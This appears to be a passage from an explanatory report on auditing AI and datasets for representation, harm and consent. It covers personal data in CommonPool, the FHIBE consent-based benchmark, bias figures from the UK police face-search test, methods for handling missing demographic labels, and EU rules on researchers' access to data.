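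The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so the 168 confirmed documents suggest a total of about 168,000. The sampling error of such a rare count is roughly its square root, here about 13. Because the researchers were making several estimates at once, they allowed about two and a half times that error on either side, which gave a range of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, since their search would miss most résumés in other languages and those of anyone without a public profile.

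Many of these people presumably published their résumés to find work. Most of the documents with a traceable date were online before 2022, when few people could have foreseen this use. Some résumés also gave details of other people, such as referees and the applicants' children.

The curators had tried to protect people by blurring faces, although users can switch the blurring off. To test the blurring, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the curators' tool had found none, and a manual check confirmed human faces in 854 of them. Scaling this up to the full dataset gives an estimate of 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces. Most of the faces were tiny, so the number of recognisable people is smaller.

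The missed faces also tended to be younger and in darker images. The darkness of the images is a good reason to test for a racial disparity by comparing the tool's miss rates across skin tones, but it does not establish one, because brightness depends on lighting as well as skin colour.

Exposure is also riskier for some people than for others. The sample included 22 entries that linked a full name to an LGBTQ+ identity. In one, a high school student had given a news site a photograph and an interview about a queer event. The student presumably agreed to the article, but an entry in a training set can reach people who never read the article, including some who might be hostile.

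### What websites allow

Auditors can read the instructions that websites publish about what they permit, since they cannot ask the owners of millions of sites. Most websites have a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of the site that crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, should avoid. Many also have terms of service. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined both for about 14,000 web domains behind three text collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Almost 4,000 of these domains were the largest sources, and 10,000 were a random sample of domains that appear in all three collections. The study used an internet archive to recover monthly versions of the instructions from January 2016 to April 2024.

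Text counted as restricted if its website completely barred at least one crawler from a list of those run by AI developers and web archives. The restricted share of text in the three collections rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year. News sites changed most, with the restricted share of news text from the largest sources rising from 3% to nearly 45%.

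These totals overstate how much text was closed to any one developer. In the largest C4 sources, websites barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of the text but Meta's from only 4.1%. They barred Google's search crawler from 1.0%, which suggests that most of them objected to AI training but not to appearing in search results.

Websites' terms of service and robots.txt files often conflicted. Terms of service restricted the use of 45–55% of the text, far more than robots.txt did, but most crawlers do not read terms of service. Robots.txt is not legally enforceable, though terms of service may be. Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt would restrict a further 2–4% of the text by April 2025.

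In that same month, 21.4% of the image links in the CommonPool sample failed. The website refused access in 19% of these cases, or about 4% of the sample. Hong and colleagues could open some of the refused images by hand, so the websites had probably detected and blocked the download program. The program followed instructions attached to individual images but ignored robots.txt, so a website owner who wanted to keep it out had to mark every image separately.

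Even perfect compliance with websites' restrictions would show only what the sites' owners allowed. A forum's owner might allow crawlers without asking the people who write the posts, or block all crawlers and then sell the posts to one AI company. Longpre and colleagues do not treat the absence of a restriction as consent.

### Testing withdrawal

An auditor can test whether withdrawing consent works by recruiting a volunteer whose data is in a dataset, helping them request deletion and then looking for the data again. The search should cover the current version, earlier versions, copies on other websites and any datasets built from the original.

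The first obstacle is usually finding out that a dataset contains one's data. Hugging Face, the platform that distributes CommonPool, offers a tool for searching the dataset and opting out, but few people in the dataset are likely to know it exists. Search tools also help strangers find personal information. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B and wanted them removed, one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the records was responsible, because the dataset contained only links.

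Deleting the original picture stops future downloads from that link, but the caption remains in the table, and copies elsewhere may survive. Hong and colleagues traced a military document that included a social security number to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool's copy came from a different website, so deleting the original post would not have stopped downloads through the dataset's link.

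Withdrawing a whole dataset has similar limits. Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels* reported that the creators of Tiny Images had asked users to delete their copies, but they could not enforce the request. CIFAR-10, a popular dataset of relabelled pictures from the same collection, stayed in use. Trained models are harder still to deal with, because deleting a photograph from a dataset does not necessarily remove it from them. Researchers have made image generators reproduce more than a thousand of their training pictures. Regulators have occasionally ordered companies to delete the models as well.

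### FHIBE

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a diverse set of test images that Sony's AI researchers tried to build with consent from the start. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and territories. Contractors recruited the participants, whose median pay was 12 times the local minimum wage. Participants described their own pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and software painted over bystanders.

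The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that the invitation warned people that someone might misuse their pictures, for example to make deepfakes. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony then publishes a new version of the dataset without their images and emails every registered user to ask them to delete the old one. The consent form states that Sony cannot undo research or software that others have already produced. This procedure is much more serious than an opt-out page, but it still relies on users to delete their copies.

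Collecting valid consent was difficult. The contractors delivered 28,703 images, and Sony rejected 5,855 of them, about a fifth, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because the person in the picture might not have been the one who submitted it. The researchers then searched by hand for pictures of 400 of the remaining participants and found pictures of 14 of them online. This does not prove fraud, since people post their own photographs, but Sony removed the 14 as well. Higher payments for groups that were hard to recruit may have tempted some people to submit pictures of strangers.

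FHIBE's images cost nearly $308,500, and checking, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total is roughly $74 for each published image, excluding the work of 25 staff over two to three years. Collecting 12.8 billion images at the contractors' average price of $10.75 would cost about $138 billion. FHIBE is also small for some of the comparisons it was meant to allow. When the researchers divided it by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, the median group had nine images, too few to estimate an error rate precisely.

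FHIBE's terms of use protect participants but also restrict auditors. They forbid training AI on the images, except to detect or reduce bias. They also forbid using the images to test tools for law enforcement or for sorting people into biometric categories. This second rule would probably prevent an auditor from using FHIBE to repeat the Gender Shades study of software that classifies faces as male or female.

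### Does requiring consent skew the data?

People who agree to take part are not a random sample, so a strict consent rule can make a dataset less representative. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a population, and 30% of its members agree to provide a photograph, compared with 60% of everyone else. The group's share of the dataset is then:

(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 11%

The developer can correct a group's share of the dataset by recruiting more of its members, but this will not help if those who refuse differ from those who agree. If most people with facial scars refuse, for instance, the dataset will contain few scarred faces even if it balances race and sex well.

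FHIBE has some of these problems. Sony wanted roughly equal numbers of people in each combination of age, pronoun and ancestry, but ended up with too few older people. It required participants to pass a short English test. It also excluded residents of mainland China and of four US states, including Illinois and Texas, where companies have faced large penalties under biometric privacy laws. Removing suspicious images made the imbalance worse, because those images more often showed older or lighter-skinned people.

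Scraped data has its own skew, however. The table compares FHIBE with three image sets whose developers did not obtain the subjects' consent. The locations for those three sets are estimates. A higher visual diversity score means the images vary more.

| | FHIBE | FACET | COCO | MIAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent from the people shown | Yes | No | No | No |
| Images from Africa | 44.7% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
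| Images from Europe and North America | 10.4% | 57.5% | 82.5% | 79.0% |
| Images from high-income economies | 11.5% | 54.0% | 89.1% | 87.5% |
| Visual diversity score | 69.6 | 93.5 | 86.2 | 151.2 |

FHIBE covers countries outside the rich world much better, but its images are less varied. Its subjects tend to be centered and close to the camera. Many systems performed better on it than on scraped images, and Xiang and colleagues think this uniformity is probably part of the reason. A vendor that tested only on FHIBE might therefore overestimate how well its system works. Respecting website owners' wishes could have a similar effect on text datasets, since a collection that followed robots.txt would lose more news and social media than company websites and online shops.

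Prabhu and Birhane raise a different worry, that paying for consent could fill datasets with people who need the money. In FHIBE, 71.5% of the images come from lower-middle-income economies. Generous pay is fairer than none, but it can make an offer hard to refuse. Even so, FHIBE is good evidence that getting consent is practical for a test set of a few thousand people, where the developer can recruit to fill gaps. At present prices, paying for consent is impractical for training sets with billions of images.

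### When consent is not enough

A signature or a ticked box can be weak evidence of consent. Hong and colleagues cite the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who argues that people receive too many privacy notices, and know too little about what companies can infer from their data, to make informed choices. An auditor who only checks that every record has a form will miss this problem. Auditors would learn more by asking a sample of participants what they thought would happen to their data and what they would have lost by refusing.

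People also consent only for themselves, but their data can be used to make predictions about others. In a well-known case, the US retailer Target worked out from ordinary purchases that a teenager was pregnant. Suppose 10,000 shoppers willingly tell a retailer about their pregnancies and let it study their purchases. The retailer can then use the patterns to guess which of its millions of other customers are pregnant, although they have told it nothing. Every record of pregnancy in the study has valid consent, but most of the people affected had no say. To find the harm, an auditor would have to examine how the retailer uses the predictions.

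Using personal data without consent is not always unlawful. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows several other grounds, including a legal obligation, a task in the public interest and the "legitimate interests" of the organisation. A hospital, for example, may have to keep certain records whether or not patients agree. A company that relies on legitimate interests has to weigh them against the rights of the people concerned. For CommonPool, that assessment would have to cover the sensitive material in the dataset and the fact that few people expected this use of their data.

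The GDPR protects personal data even if it is already public, whereas California's privacy law exempts some information that people have made public themselves. The same photograph could therefore be lawful training data for one company and not for another, even though the person in it consented to neither use. Auditors should record consent and legal basis separately, because a regulator may care mainly about the legal basis, while the person in the photograph may only want to know why nobody asked for their consent.

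## One police face search system under all three kinds of audit

British police can search for an unknown face among about 19 million custody images, the photographs officers take of people they detain. The images are in the Police National Database, which forces across the UK use to share intelligence. In December 2025 the Home office, the UK's interior ministry, published *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the search software by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. An auditor can use that test and the reporting around it to ask about representation, harm and consent in a single system.

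### How a search works

An officer might start with a still from a doorbell camera. Cognitec's software scores each custody image for its similarity to the still and returns the closest matches. It can leave out any that score below a threshold. A higher threshold excludes more wrong faces, but also some right ones.

According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 searches a month. A trained operator looks through the results and passes any match they confirm to an investigating officer, who must find other evidence before acting on it. Police also use the searches to identify missing and dead people. The database runs version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, released in 2020. The company had reached version 5.9 by the time the test was published, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated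 Cognitec software*.

### The test

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers to search a database of about 180,000 custody images from London's Metropolitan Police. In 3,513 searches, the database also held another picture of the volunteer, and with no threshold the software ranked the right person first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches, the database held no picture of the volunteer, so any face above the threshold was wrong. The false positive rate here is the share of those searches that returned at least one face. The table gives this rate by the volunteer's group, and its last row shows how often the software found the right person when the database held their picture.

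| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
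| Right person found | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

At 0.80 the rate for Black people as a whole was 5.5%, which was not close to the rate for either Black women or Black men. Gender Shades had found a similar concentration of errors in software for a different task. The rate also differed by age. It was 5.2% for volunteers in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Black women got false positives almost 100 times as often as white women at certain settings. The ratio is imprecise. The 82 white women account for roughly 800 searches, so their rate of 0.1% is about one false positive, and a second would have halved the ratio. The rate for Black women has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points because it depends on only 60 women. But even a rate of 5% would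 be far above the rate for white women, so the bias is not in doubt.

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing nationally, refused to tell the reporters which threshold police use. According to the Home Office summary, the software finds over 99% of true matches at the operational setting. On the test photographs, it reached that rate only at thresholds of around 0.80 or below, so police probably use a threshold in that range, shown on the left-hand side of the table.

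### Representation: the test set and the real database

The National Physical Laboratory's database had about 30,000 images for each of the six groups in the table, which makes the groups easier to compare. The photographs of the volunteers were less realistic. Most volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras, and the rest were police cadets. Their faces were in focus and large in the frame, and the photographers retook blurred shots. Stills from shop security cameras are seldom as good, and the laboratory accepts that the threshold may need adjusting for image quality. It reported no separate error rates for another 24 volunteers, who were of mixed or other ethnicity.

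The laboratory gives no breakdown of the real database but cites arrest figures. Of the arrests in the six groups, 69% were of white men and 1% of Black women. If the 19 million images had the same make-up, they would include about 190,000 of Black women, roughly six times as many as in the test, and 13 million of white men, roughly 440 times as many. Each extra image of a similar-looking person is another chance of a false match, so at a given threshold the real rates could be higher for everyone, and the gap between Black women and white men could be narrower. The test established that the software is biased but did not measure how large the bias is in police work.

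Black people made up 9.6% of those arrests and 4.0% of the population of England and Wales. Representation audits usually look for people missing from the data, but the risk in a database of possible suspects falls on the people included in it.

### Harm: who comes up as a wrong match

A false match directly affects someone in the database who looks like the person in the search photograph, usually someone from the same group. Using a threshold of 0.70, the laboratory estimated who would be wrongly matched if the search photographs had the same mix of groups as arrests. Black women made up 9% of the top-ranked wrong faces but only 1% of arrests. The corresponding figures were 27% and 7% for Asian men, 16% and 9% for Black men, and 29% and 69% for white men.

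White men were still the largest group among the wrong faces, so a simple count of false matches would hide how unevenly the risk falls. The test database remained balanced, so these results are not estimates for real searches.

Human review is the most important safeguard in these searches and the least measured. A wrong face on a list does the most harm when both the operator and the investigating officer fail to reject it, and the laboratory did not test them. According to police documents cited by Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake. A year later, the police inspectorate for England and Wales examined how forces use the searches. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an account of the inspection written by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software,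 reports that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without enough checks. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, so people had to check the results of about 216,000 searches.

### The threshold that lasted a month

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

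These figures count possible matches, right or wrong, so they don't show how many useful leads were lost. On the test photographs, even a threshold of 0.90 kept 91.9% of the correct matches. Either most of the matches that disappeared were wrong, or pictures from real cases score much lower than the test photographs and the police lost many correct matches as well. Both are probably true to some extent. Possible matches need not become leads. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that almost 98% of searches produced no match or intelligence lead. The police could have learned more by rerunning a sample of solved cases at both thresholds and counting how many culprits dropped out of the results.

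A very high threshold has its own bias. At 0.90 the software made no false matches, but it found fewer of the Black volunteers (86.9%) than of the white (91.3%) or Asian ones (97.9%). Police using that setting would be less likely to identify a missing Black person than a missing white or Asian person. At 0.85 the differences in false positives were not statistically significant, and the software still found 97.4% of the right people. That looks like a reasonable compromise, if the results are similar on real images.

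### Events up to late 2026

A deputy commissioner at the ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Two elected police and crime commissioners, writing for their association, the APCC, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. Earlier in 2025, the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025).

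The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm and planned to try it in operations in early 2026. In November 2026, the Home Office promised it to forces from the following year in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), which described it as "without bias". The ministry had earlier said only that the algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". The old software's false positive results would meet that standard at a threshold of 0.85, so much depends on the threshold forces choose.

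The government also plans to require independent bias testing and to create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called in September for a new regulator for AI generally. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the police plan but asks whether the watchdog will have enough resources. In mid-November the bill had not yet reached Parliament.

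### Consent: whose images the police hold

The volunteers gave informed consent for their pictures to be used to evaluate police face recognition, but the laboratory mentions no such consent from the roughly 116,000 people whose custody images filled the test database.

The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allows police in England and Wales to photograph people in custody without their consent, and to keep the pictures for purposes related to crime. In 2012 the High Court ruled against the Metropolitan Police's policy on keeping photographs of people who were never convicted. Since a Home Office review in 2017, such people have been able to request deletion, but to do so they must know that the police still hold the image.

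Wilding and Milmo found in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the database includes large numbers of people who were never charged. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, in *Spike in the use of retrospective facial recognition sparks privacy concerns* (2023), accuses forces of failing to delete unconvicted people's images as the law requires. The 2026 inspection gives this some support, since CaraComp reports that forces were holding custody photographs they should have deleted.

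Someone the police arrested by mistake ten years ago may therefore still risk a false match in every search. Deleting their picture would end that risk whatever the match threshold, but an auditor comparing error rates would have no reason to suggest deleting it.

### Where the framings conflict

A vendor that wants to reduce false matches among Black women would probably want to train on more photographs of them, and police custody images would be a convenient source. Using those images would improve representation, but the people in them never agreed to the first use of their photographs, let alone this one. IBM's Diversity in Faces had a similar problem with photographs from Flickr. Paying volunteers avoids the problem, and FHIBE's developers did this for a test set, but training sets are usually far larger.

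Equal error rates can also lead to wider use. The Home Office commissioned the laboratory's test alongside work to increase face searching significantly. If police ran 1,000 searches for Black women and 1,000 for white women, none of whom were in the database, then at the 0.80 rates about 99 searches in the first group and one in the second would return a false match. If police then ran ten times as many searches with a new algorithm that had a 1% rate for both groups, 100 searches in each group would return a false match. This would remove the disparity but double the total number of false matches. For people who object to the tool itself, a good audit result could therefore make matters worse. Auditors should report the number of searches along with the error rates.

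A third difficulty is that measuring harm requires sensitive records. To find out whom the police wrongly investigated, an auditor needs to know whom the system matched, their ethnicity, what officers did next and whether they later ruled the person out. These records name innocent people and the crimes the police linked them to. Deleting the records promptly protects those people but destroys the evidence of what happened to them. One compromise is to follow a limited sample of searches, publish the totals and then delete the individual records.

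| Question | What it revealed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Test groups were balanced, but the photographs were better than most police images | The make-up of the national database and of the software's training data |
| Harm | False positives were much more common for Black women and Asian people at likely settings | How often officers caught the errors, and how many people they wrongly questioned |
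| Consent | Police hold images without consent, including some they should have deleted | Whether the software makes more mistakes about some groups than others |

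## Missing demographic data and limited access

The National Physical Laboratory knew each volunteer's demographic group and could run the police software as often as it liked. Most auditors lack at least one of these advantages. They may have thousands of decisions but no group labels (data on each person's demographic group), or they may have no access to the system or its records at all.

### Asking people, or guessing

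The simplest way to get group labels is to ask people to report their own, usually on the application form. Their answers are the best evidence of how they identify, but many don't answer, and some employers never ask. The pymetrics records had large gaps of this kind. Applicants who expect discrimination may be among the most likely to leave the question blank.

Without answers, auditors can estimate race from names and addresses. A common US method, Bayesian improved surname geocoding, combines census figures on the racial make-up of each surname and each neighbourhood. Suppose for simplicity that everyone is either Black or white, and that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its white residents. The probability that the applicant is Black is then:

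(0.40 × 3) / (0.40 × 3 + 0.60 × 1) ≈ 67%

The method assumes that, within each race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. It works worst for people who live mainly among another group, such as a Black applicant with a common surname in a mostly white suburb. It can also go wrong when someone takes a spouse's surname.

Wrong labels tend to make a gap look smaller. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.76. The auditor sorts applicants by name and address into a "white" list that is 90% white and a "Black" list that is 80% Black. If the mistakes have nothing to do with who gets selected, the auditor will measure:

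"white" list: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 38% = 48.8%

"Black" list: 0.8 × 38% + 0.2 × 50% = 40.4%

The impact ratio is now 0.83, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass. But mistakes can also exaggerate a gap. If the Black applicants on the "white" list come from richer areas and tend to have stronger applications, the "Black" list will contain a disproportionate share of weaker Black applicants. An auditor can check for this by running the method on applicants who stated their race.

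Labelling people by appearance requires a photograph or video, which many records lack, and both human labellers and software make mistakes. An auditor who labelled applicants by sex with the IBM classifier tested in the Gender Shades study would have counted about a third of darker-skinned women as men. Apparent race can still be the right measure when an audit examines how a recruiter treats people after seeing their photographs, because the recruiter also goes by appearance.

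### Bounds on a selection rate

An auditor can also leave the labels missing and calculate how much they could affect the results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) does this for audits published under New York City's law on hiring tools. Of the 116 audits it covers, 83% lacked race or sex labels for some applicants, and several lacked them for well over half.

Suppose a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and another *x* applicants have no label. The group's true selection rate lies between these bounds:

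*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

If a tool selected 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and another 100 applicants have no demographic label, the published selection rate for the group is 0.50, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. If all the unlabelled applicants belong to the group, the rate is 0.25 if the tool rejected all of them and 0.75 if it selected all of them.

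Dividing these bounds on a group's selection rate by the most selected group's rate gives bounds on the impact ratio. If the most selected group's rate is 0.60, the published ratio is 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the bounds are 0.42 and 1.25. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 under this worst-case assumption.

The assumption is extreme, because the unlabelled applicants cannot all belong to every group at once. Gerchick and colleagues also tried a milder one, in which unlabelled applicants have the same demographic mix as labelled ones. If the group in the example makes up 30% of labelled applicants, it gains 30 of the unlabelled ones instead of 100, and its selection rate lies between 50/130 and 80/130, or 0.38 and 0.62. Under the milder assumption, 28% of the impact ratios in the New York audits could fall below 0.8.

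Gerchick and colleagues reviewed research on how employers collect demographic data and doubt that the milder assumption holds in practice. The two percentages are the shares of results for which the published figures are not enough to determine whether a tool breaks the four-fifths rule, not estimates of how many tools break it.

Vendors could narrow the range without collecting more personal data, because they know which unlabelled applicants their tools selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report this. Suppose the tool in the example selected 40 of the 100 unlabelled applicants. The group's selection rate is lowest if only the 60 rejected applicants belong to it (50/160) and highest if only the 40 selected ones do (90/140), so the range shrinks to between 0.31 and 0.64. This won't help much with very small groups. Many of the New York audits had few or no applicants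 labelled Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and even a little missing data meant the impact ratio for this group could take almost any value.

### Consent to be classified

To test whether a tool discriminates by race, someone has to record or estimate people's race, which many people have good reason to keep private. When an applicant leaves the question blank, an auditor who infers their race from their surname overrides their choice not to be classified. But if auditors always respect that choice, the companies that applicants trust least may be the hardest to audit, because fewer of their applicants would disclose their race.

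The objection to inferring demographic traits is weaker when the auditor needs only a total and discards the individual estimates. It is much stronger for traits such as sexual orientation, where a stored guess could harm someone whether or not it is correct. Asking applicants for this information on a separate form that recruiters never see, and explaining what it is for, would probably reduce the need to guess.

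*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examines the conflict between non-discrimination and data protection in EU law. The GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a company can compare men with women more easily than it can compare ethnic groups. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gave providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, a legal basis for using special categories to detect and correct bias. That basis does not cover organisations that use those systems or providers of other AI.

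The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extended this legal basis to both. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. In January, as the National Law Review reported, the EU's data protection bodies had asked lawmakers to allow such processing only where strictly necessary, and the final text does so. An organisation must meet six conditions:

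- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias;
- technical limits restrict reuse, and security measures include pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes;
- only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access;
- no other party receives the data or has access to them;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends;
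- its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions protect people from misuse of their data, but they make outside scrutiny harder. On a plain reading, a company that relies on this legal basis cannot pass ethnicity data to an academic or journalist, even for an audit. It is less clear whether a contractor working on the company's instructions counts as another party. Anyone repeating the audit may also have to collect the labels again, because the company should have deleted the first set.

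The regulation does not require the organisations it newly covers to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must do so, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the duties for one large class of these systems, which includes hiring tools, will apply only from December 2027. Until then, providers of systems in that class may use sensitive data to look for bias, but the AI Act does not require them to.

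### What each level of access can answer

An auditor with perfect labels still needs something to analyse. The table compares three levels of access to the supermarket chain's hiring tool.

| Access | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the system | Does a woman's name lower the score of an otherwise identical application? | How many real women did the tool reject? |
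| Seeing decision records | What share of women reached a recruiter, and did recruiters follow the scores? | Did the tool cause the gap, or did the applicants differ? |
| Inspecting the model and training data | What does the tool predict, from which information, and whose data did the vendor use? | How does the chain use the scores? |

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should always be able to at least query a system with inputs they choose. Querying doesn't expose the vendor's code or data, and an auditor can reuse the same test on a different model. They also consider the evidence more conclusive, because the auditor knows the response came from the system itself.

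They accept that queries reveal little about a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and may not provide the evidence needed for a legal claim. Queries about fictitious patients, for example, could not have shown that the algorithm for choosing patients for extra care understated Black patients' needs, because showing this required records of real patients' health.

Some auditors get an intermediate level of access. An auditor may see the probability a language model assigned to each possible answer, as well as the answer it gave. Gerchick and colleagues mention a proposal for companies to let auditors run any test on a model's internal workings through a remote connection, without handing over the model. At every level of access, a system may behave differently in tests than in use.

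How much access an audit needs depends partly on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption that stands until someone disproves it. In the New York example, an impact ratio somewhere between 0.42 and 1.25 proves neither compliance nor a violation. If the law presumes that the tool is fair, the vendor benefits from the missing labels and has little reason to collect more, but if the vendor has to prove fairness, the missing labels count against it.

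### The tools auditors have

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, studied how auditors cope in practice. They catalogued 390 audit tools, counting checklists and statements of principle as well as software. They also interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms.

About half of the tools were for setting or managing standards, and only 8% of those came with code or data. Roughly 120 tools were for measuring a system's performance. Just over 40 helped auditors collect their own data, and only about a dozen gave them controlled access to a company's data or models. For-profit companies built three-quarters of the controlled-access tools but only 19% of the data-collection tools. An outsider who needs access to a company's data or models therefore usually depends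 on a tool that a company built and can withdraw.

Practitioners said this dependence threatened their independence. One from a campaign group said the people companies let in are usually "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Others objected that companies often make auditors explain in advance what they plan to test. A journalist warned that "inside access can actually be a trap" because it offers such a limited view, and preferred to analyse a system's outputs from outside.

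Auditors often still have much to do after they obtain the data. A government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and choosing useful measures. The researchers found no tools made for cleaning or managing audit data, although several practitioners wanted them. Their catalogue covers mostly English-language tools that had been advertised or listed publicly by their makers. Private tools may fill some of these gaps, but they would be little help to outsiders. The interviewees came largely from the researchers' own networks in North America and Europe.

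### The legal risks of scraping

Auditors who cannot get data from a company often use a program to collect it from the company's website, known as scraping, or ask users to donate data on what they see. They have come to rely more on these methods as official sources have closed. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta shut its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*.

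Platforms' terms of service often forbid scraping and false accounts. The practitioners Ojewale and colleagues interviewed were especially worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers that has no clear exemption for public-interest research. One journalist called the amount of legal work needed to launch even one tool "insane".

The criminal risk in the United States now looks smaller than these interviews suggest. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case brought by researchers who wanted to test websites for discrimination, a federal court found in 2020 that breaking a website's terms of service was not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Platforms can still sue auditors for breach of contract or close their accounts. In Europe, auditors who scrape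 people's posts are processing personal data and need a legal basis under the GDPR.

In 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of researchers who had been auditing its advertising with a tool called Ad Observer, even though the volunteers who donated data through the tool had consented. Facebook at first implied that a privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required it to act, but backed down from that explanation after the commission called it inaccurate.

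### Researcher access in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data, but only from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 40 of the act creates separate routes for public authorities, for researchers who want public data, and for "vetted" researchers who need data that is not public (Van de Kerkhof, *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access*, 2025). The route for vetted researchers opened on 29 October 2025 (Agence Europe, *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data*, 2025).

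According to European Commission guidance (2025), vetted researchers must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge. These risks include discrimination. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports further conditions from a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Researchers must be free of commercial interests, meet security standards and apply separately for each platform, but they need not be based in the EU.

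The regulator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision. For most platforms, this is Ireland's media regulator. Its guidance, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, tells researchers to consider first whether public data would be enough.

As of mid-September 2026, almost a year after the route opened, regulators had not approved any applications for non-public data. One difficulty is knowing what to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller described these as superficial. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) had already warned of legal, technical and organisational barriers.

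The Commission has enforced the right to public data at least once. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026) reports that it fined X €120 million in December 2025, in part because the platform's advertising archive was too opaque and unreliable for researchers to use. X had also failed to give researchers access to public data, according to FOX 41 Yakima's *X appeals EU's 120-mn-euro fine over digital content violations*. X is challenging the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the case on X's side.

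Some audits could become much easier if regulators start approving researchers' applications for data. LinkedIn did not tell Imana and colleagues the gender of the people who saw their job advertisements. It is on the EU's list of very large platforms, so a vetted researcher could now ask for that data, if the company has it. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the services under these rules, classing ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

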